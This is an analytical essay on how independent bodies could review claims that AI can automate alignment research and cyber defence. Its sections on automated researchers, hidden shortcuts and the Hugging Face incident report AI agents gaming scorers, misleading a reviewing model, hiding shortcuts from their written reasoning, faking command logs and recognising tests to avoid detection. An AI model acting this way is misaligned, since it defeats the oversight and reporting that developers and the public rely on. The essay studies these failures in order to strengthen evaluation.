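Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common, and that testing before release has become less reliable as a result. Small clues can reveal a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system doing research that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested can see the name. A human researcher would probably avoid that mistake, but might not notice subtler clues in how a test is written.

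Suppose a model would sabotage 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. In 200 tests it would commit sabotage once on average, and there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the testers saw none. If it could not recognise tests, it would commit sabotage ten times on average. The finding by Souly and colleagues is therefore reassuring only to the extent that their tests were hard to distinguish from real tasks. SDI's testers did not have this problem, because a dummy warhead could not detect a test and change its behaviour.

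### Nine agents and a weak teacher

A person supervising a much stronger AI is like a weak teacher with a gifted student. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team studied this problem by having a small AI model teach a larger one. The teacher labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from the labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

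W is the teacher's score, S is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and C is the score the student would reach by learning from correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, including Leike, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student was eight times the size of the teacher and had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents thought of their own methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

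The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were refining their methods on the same test that produced the 0.97. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected they had applied the method badly, which may be true, but nobody has yet shown that it works at that scale.

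The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they did not need the teacher. On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. When the researchers blocked some of these tricks, the agents found others. Each trick could raise the PGR without helping anyone learn how to supervise a stronger system.

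A more basic limit is that calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. The researchers had them because the problems were easy enough for people to mark, but they often wouldn't have them when testing an AI that surpassed human experts.

### Ten known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a broader experiment. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten faults in small, freely available models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, the agents had up to 48 hours to read the literature, try out training methods and raise the model's scores on three to five tests. The researchers hid one further test from the agents.

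The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary. Scores also improved on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research on a fault that people already know how to measure.

The summary alone could still give too favourable an impression. On deception, it reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best scores from several runs, each with many attempts (more than 150 in one run). The 20% is the average score of proposals from six people, who had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates a score.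 If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high.

Anthropic also reports that the fixes did not degrade the models' other abilities, but the study's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected a method only when a loss was statistically clear, which at their sample sizes took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. Another version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

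The part most relevant to the larger claim used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to devise training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 examples, but the two models scored almost the same on an index of general ability (156 and 158), and the early version had already received some alignment training. The 65% was also measured with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the results on Petri, whereas the main experiment had used Petri as a separate check.

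The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the plans and later searched for cheating, so it was checking the work of copies of itself. The 39 cases include only the cheating it caught, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

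### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

Google has found that training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

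Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who saw only the 61% drop would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 112 in an initial 1,000 shortcuts to about 459 in 1,260.

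In a comparable run, Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in other models. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise models' reasoning. A reviewer should ask every developer whether it has penalised its model's reasoning, even by accident, before accepting a low rate of cheating from a monitor that depends on that reasoning.

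### Errors that reviewers miss

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two ways people can check an AI's research. They can judge the work itself or the process that produced it. Researchers have proposed methods, known as scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge unaided. For example, two models might debate a long argument so that a person has to judge only the step on which the models disagree. To check the process, researchers can study how an AI behaves in many situations and examine its internal workings.

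Carlsmith's best argument for the plan is that AI agents can do a huge amount of the experimental work needed to improve both kinds of check. The agents could begin by making their own work easier to inspect, so they would not have to solve alignment first. But Carlsmith is unsure how far AI assistance can go, and struggles to imagine it enabling ordinary online workers to evaluate new string theory research. Alignment researchers might be in much the same position when evaluating a superintelligence's work.

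Bowkis and colleagues make the strongest objection, which applies even if no agent is scheming. Much alignment research depends on judgements that experts often get wrong, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in real use. When developers train an AI to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones those reviewers overlook. Other sciences recover from such mistakes because later experiments expose them, but in alignment a mistake might be discovered only after a company had released a dangerous system, much as Parnas expected a war to be the first real trial of SDI's software.

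They also think reviewers could go badly wrong when combining evidence that is individually sound. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work, and together provide no more evidence than one paper would, it falls only to about 1 in 9. AI makes this mistake more likely, because copies of one model may have written all ten papers and another copy may have reviewed them.

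Layered safeguards have the same problem, because an attack can get through every layer if the layers share a fault. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or in the same ways. Developers increasingly combine several imperfect techniques, so whether those techniques fail together matters more than how well any one of them performs alone.

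AI reviewers are not yet good enough to settle these worries. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces a test called HackBench and finds that current AI research agents cannot locate cheating well enough. It also finds that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas.

### Keeping pace

The strongest argument that alignment research can keep up is that AI agents are cheap and can be run in large numbers. Each of Wen's agents cost about $22 an hour, and a company could in principle run thousands at once and do months of human research in hours. Chen and colleagues gave some of their agents an experienced researcher's idea to start from. Those agents did no better than those that chose their own direction, so a shortage of human ideas may not slow this kind of work.

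AI is also getting better at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, though the uncertainty range was wide (1.15 to 4.37). The models' advantage had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores showed no such acceleration.

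TasteVal is evidence that AI can do research, not that it is aligned. An accountant can be excellent at accounting and still steal from clients. Research skill also helps a company make its models more capable, so faster research does not by itself help alignment catch up with capabilities.

Capability research may gain more from automation than alignment research does. Chen and colleagues point out that capability research gets quicker feedback, because a developer can easily measure whether a model has become better at mathematics. Their own agents tried hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on a project for three days, a team running one trial at a time could manage about ten a month.

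Someone also has to decide what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments, which AI will probably soon do very well, from working out what alignment means and how to test for it. The second job is often the hardest part of an experiment, and AI is not obviously good at it. In August 2026 Anthropic released a test of whether models can pick, from two safety research proposals, the one that experienced researchers prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

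Another Anthropic study found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Google's Argon report found that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated overall, and that people were still involved even where AI had taken over some of the work.

### What would count as evidence?

This is the hardest of the three AI claims to review, partly because it has no agreed measure of success. Reviewers of the other two can count exploited software flaws or cases of a disease, but a model that behaves well for a year may be aligned or may not yet have been in a situation where it would misbehave. Developers do not always set a target either. Cheng noticed in November that Anthropic's public roadmap of its highest-priority safety goals contained no goal for alignment.

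The defence and the threat may also have the same faults. American engineers designed SDI's software and Soviet engineers designed the warheads, so a programming error in one was unlikely to appear in the other. An AI supervisor, however, may have been trained on the same data as the system it supervises, or be a copy of it. If training has taught both that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable, the supervisor will not report it.

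Trials with known answers can avoid some of these problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking one team to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, helped by AI, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents the records of a research project that finished after the agents' training data ended, to see whether they reach the right conclusion.

A reviewer could use the hidden errors to test whether supervision still works as the supervised model gets further ahead of its supervisor. Suppose a supervisor finds 90% of the errors planted by a model one generation ahead of it, 87% of those planted by a model two generations ahead, and 84% for a model three ahead. That slow decline would be evidence for the claim. A fall from 90% to 70% to 40% would be strong evidence against it. The reviewer should repeat the trial with supervisors from a different developer. If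 the new supervisors find many errors that the original one missed, the original supervisor probably shares blind spots with the models that planted them.

Evidence from real use would help too. Before releasing a model, a developer could publicly forecast how often the model will cheat or exceed its instructions, then let outsiders compare the forecast with a year of records. Alignment gains that lasted through extensive further training would also support the claim, but Chen and colleagues did not test for this. Falling rates of detected cheating should support the claim only if the search covers what the model did as well as what it wrote. If a model passed its assessment and was later caught sabotaging research, that would count heavily against the claim, because the assessment would have missed the kind of behaviour it was meant to detect.

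Even a long series of good results would be most reliable for models about as capable as those tested. The claim is about systems that nobody has built yet, so a developer relying on it should have to repeat the trials with each new model before using that model to assess the next.

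## Who could review these claims today, and how

Few organisations could carry out these trials alone. Those with access to unreleased AI models mostly test whether a model is dangerous, while those that have judged whether a defence works, such as the American Physical Society (APS), rarely have that access.

### The candidates

| Reviewer | Who pays | What it can use | Who controls publication | Usual pace | Has it judged a defence? |
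|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Models that companies share | The institute, within its agreements | Weeks | Safeguards built into models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Models that companies share | The Commerce Department | Weeks | Mostly not |
| METR | Donors | Whatever each company agrees to | METR, after company redactions | Weeks | Monitoring of AI agents |
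| International AI Safety Report | British government | Published research | Its expert writers | Yearly, with updates | Only by summarising others |
| UN scientific panel on AI | UN and its donors | Published research | The panel | Yearly | No |
| National Academies | A sponsor for each study | Published research, sometimes secrets | The Academies, after any security review | A year or more | Yes |
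| JASON | Government agencies | Secrets | The agency that asked | A summer | Yes |
| APS | Members and foundations | Mostly published research | APS, after any security review | One to three years | Yes |

CAISI has little money and an uncertain position in Washington. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) leads a classified assessment of how capable new models are at cyber operations, and developers may be asked for up to 30 days of early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal that points out a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it.

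The proposal would give the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, at a cost of roughly $30–75 million in the first year. According to the proposal, CAISI probably lacks the staff to do the testing in 30 days. These centres would depend on the Defense Department for money, not on AI companies, so they would be poorly placed to judge a defence that the department was promoting.

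METR is better funded than it used to be. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

The UN General Assembly created its 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise existing research. The panel does not test models, and its remit excludes military uses of AI, so it would have difficulty assessing defences against hostile states.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, has more relevant experience. In 2010 it studied whether missile-defence sensors could tell warheads from decoys, but the public got only an unclassified summary. The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons took it over. The National Academies have assessed both missile defence and AI in biology, but they too rely heavily on government sponsors, and they cut staff in 2025 after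 losing federal contracts.

### METR's four weeks on the Hugging Face attack

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how quickly outsiders can work. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published its report on 26 August. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to fill gaps identified in their draft reports. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. They ended with about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

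The agents had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which perhaps 30–40% of the targets could not be beaten in the intended way. Agents given these targets looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

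Agents had faked part of the record of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Reviewers of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had to worry about inaccurate instruments, but not about missiles altering their own test data.

METR checked how complete its data were by picking 100 messages at random and tracing each to the agent that had sent it. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

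The inquiry had serious limits. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. None covered whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would help. METR could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI let METR quote only 30 extracts of raw reasoning.

Three people could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model's agents overlooked a large amount of data when making one chart, reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and described a plainly malicious act too favorably. METR did not notice the agents lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

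METR also acknowledged that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. The policy writer Anton Leicht complained that evaluators got "all of six days" and then had to explain everything they had not been allowed to do. METR had proposed a wider kind of investigation that would look for causes in a model's training. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. A quick inquiry can establish the basic facts, but somebody needs to follow it with a longer one to assess whether the defences were adequate.

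### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing used to take place shortly before release, on a finished model. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model can do harm while a company is still using it internally. The Hugging Face attack is an example, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that evaluators cannot test these procedures from outside the company.

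In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access like an employee's. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant business with the company. They also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, a safeguard that a single mixed panel lacks.

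Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition about other business.

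OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November. Three of them will examine defences as well as dangers, though only defences against OpenAI's own models:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
- Transluce has six weeks to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
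- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed in its largest training run of one kind.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

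Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, are still better than those METR accepted when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm an awkward fact. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

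As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, placing evaluators inside an AI company proves nothing by itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. This would also suit claims about AI defences, provided that someone other than the developer can add claims to be tested.

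Evaluators may also grow too friendly with the companies they evaluate. Leicht thinks this danger will shrink if the government requires companies to admit evaluators, because a company could no longer refuse a critical one. He also suggests rotating the staff, but concedes that social pressure would remain and that somebody in government would have to oversee the evaluators.

Embedding evaluators helps least with claims about software and pandemics, because an evaluator in Anthropic's office cannot see whether a hospital has installed its software updates or how long a vaccine trial took.

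### Auditors and a revived OTA

Companies can withdraw voluntary access. The Council on Foreign Relations has published a proposal to put several years of company funding and model access into one agreement, so that a company could not quietly drop either. Legislators could also make review compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outside experts judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

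*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an industry of private auditors, so that companies are not "grading their own homework" and governments do not need to supply all the expertise. But an auditor whose income comes from the companies it audits has a reason to be lenient, so a public body should choose the auditor even if the company pays.

Auditors also need a clear standard. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Many commitments used phrases like "as appropriate", so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the weakness could be fixed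 now. But an audit that found perfect compliance with a framework would not by itself show that any defence worked.

A revived Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could judge defences directly. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would require little more than money. That law also lets OTA's board of legislators subpoena documents, a power that METR lacks. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for OTA, but the final budget did not include the money.

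Opponents of reviving OTA argue that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) already does this work. A review that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration in 2019 recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead. That would be quicker than building a new office. A revived OTA would also face the political risks that helped close it, though GAO faces political risks too. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

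### Borrowed safety terms

Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and evaluators have borrowed terms from safety engineering without the methods that gave those terms their meaning.

A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Engineers start from a limit on risk that society has accepted. Under one common standard, a protective system at the second-highest safety level may fail on no more than 0.1% of the occasions when it is needed. AI companies write safety cases arguing, for example, that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. The AI field has also changed the meaning of "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity is a staged attack that tests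 whether an organisation can detect and respond to an intruder. In AI it usually means probing a model for harmful answers.

AI developers could reply that a general-purpose model has no single use, and that nobody has a record of failures long enough to calculate a failure rate. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. These points explain why companies cannot yet give reliable numbers for rare disasters, but they do not justify using the engineers' term for an argument without a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that safety engineering can help inform tests of AI capabilities.

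The criticism is easier to answer for an AI defence than for a whole model, because a defence has a specific job. A reviewer can specify how many malicious emails a hospital's filter may miss. Khlaaf and Myers West would leave that number to democratic institutions and have technical experts measure whether the system meets it. This division is sensible because neither a developer nor a panel of physicists has special authority to decide how many break-ins a hospital should tolerate.

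### Keeping up with new models

The APS study took 21 months. An equally long study of AI that began in March 2025 would have come out in December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 five months after that start date, and at least three later generations of its models would have superseded it by the time the study was published.

The APS study was published 41 months after the Council approved it, but the physicists spent only about 14 of those months producing the report. For most of the rest, they were waiting for the Pentagon, first to promise cooperation and later to clear the text. A standing panel with signed access agreements and members who already hold security clearances could avoid much of that wait. Its members might become attached to their earlier verdicts, so perhaps a third of them should leave each year.

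Frequent updates would also help. In its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It promised another review if Anthropic's revisions affected its opinion. METR judged the conclusion separately from the quality of the evidence, which made the review easier to update.

A panel can also set conditions under which its verdict expires. For example, it might find that AI-equipped defenders stop most attacks on small networks, but specify that the finding lapses if a freely available model breaks into more than 20% of a set of defended test networks. A developer could quote the finding and leave out the condition, so the panel should put both in the same sentence.

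AI could speed up the reviews. SciFy, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, is building AI tools to assess whether technical claims are feasible. One team's system uses AI agents to gather evidence, weighs it and gives an overall rating. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* reports on the first trial, in which teams had 48 hours to assess claims about materials, for example that an additive would let a battery run at 10 volts. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement with human experts, which was DARPA's goal.

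One of the researchers recalled that experts who saw the AI's analysis changed their assessments 19% of the time. This shows that the tools are persuasive, but not whether the new assessments were better. Claims about AI defences are harder to check than claims about batteries, because the published evidence may include little about how an attacker would respond. SciFy's next trial concerned claims about AI, and its results should show how much harder they are to check. For now, a panel could use such tools to find evidence and catch arithmetic errors. It should avoid relying only on a model made by the developer under review, which METR had to do at OpenAI.

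### A review plan for one claim

Suppose a developer says that AI will give software defenders a lasting advantage by 2028. A standing panel convened by the National Academies could plan the review and judge the claim. The UK AI Security Institute could run simulated attacks, and a group like METR could check the developer's private records.

The panel would first define "advantage" as something it can count. One possible definition is that American hospitals, local governments and small businesses will have a third fewer serious break-ins in 2028 than in 2025, while both attackers and defenders use the best AI they can get. A serious break-in would be one that stops work for a day or exposes personal records. Minor intrusions would be excluded because better detection would reveal more of them, which could make defenders look worse. The AI defence should cost each organisation no more than,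 say, $20,000 a year. A public body would set the one-third target after hearing from the organisations concerned.

The panel would recruit 3,000 organisations and choose half at random to receive, from mid-2027, AI defences and help installing them. The other half would keep buying what they normally buy and get the same help in 2029. Insurers' records and the breach reports that American hospitals must already file would supply the figures for 2025.

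If 5% of organisations suffered a serious break-in each year, the panel would expect 75 among the 1,500 with AI defences. A fall of a third would make that 50. The difference of 25 is a little over twice the variation expected from chance (√125 ≈ 11), so the trial could detect such a fall but probably not a much smaller one. The panel would compare the group that received AI defences with its own record and with the other half:

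| Compared with 2025 | Compared with the other half in 2028 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Down by a third | Fewer break-ins | Supports the claim |
| Down by a third | No difference | Something else probably made organisations safer |
| Not down | Fewer break-ins | AI helps defenders, but attackers have gained at least as much |
| Not down | No difference | Counts against the claim |

Attackers might move from the protected half to the other half, so the panel should also check whether break-ins rose among similar organisations outside the trial.

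Counting real break-ins takes a year, so every three months an opposing team with no ties to the developer would use the newest models to attack simulated networks with live defenders. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* recommends "uplift" studies, which compare the same task with and without AI. In this test, the defenders would have AI in half of the runs. If attackers succeeded in 60 of 100 runs against ordinary defenders and 40 of 100 against defenders with AI, the difference would be nearly three times what chance usually produces. The UK institute reported a cost of $168 a run for its undefended network. At that rate, 200 runs would cost about $34,000 in model fees, though live defenders would raise the cost. The attackers would earn a bonus for each success and could study the defence between rounds.

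Panel members would examine unpatched flaws, victims' records and unreleased models on secure premises. They would publish a list of what they withheld and why, and release details of each flaw 90 days after a patch became available. They would keep victims' names secret.

The panel would publish its definitions and pass marks in January 2027, before collecting any results, so that outsiders could see any later change. In its review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, METR (2025) had to delete a comparison with an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The developer would get 14 days to read each report and could ask the panel to remove details of unpatched flaws, personal data or trade secrets, with a written reason for each request. The panel would make the final decision and publish the developer's reply and any dissent by its own members.

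"By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, so the panel would stop counting break-ins on 31 December 2028. It would publish its verdict on 30 June 2029, because organisations often discover break-ins months later. If fewer than 60% of the chosen organisations had installed the AI defences, the verdict would be "untested" rather than "false". A good result in 2029 would show an advantage but not that it would last, so the panel would count again in 2030, against attackers using that year's models.
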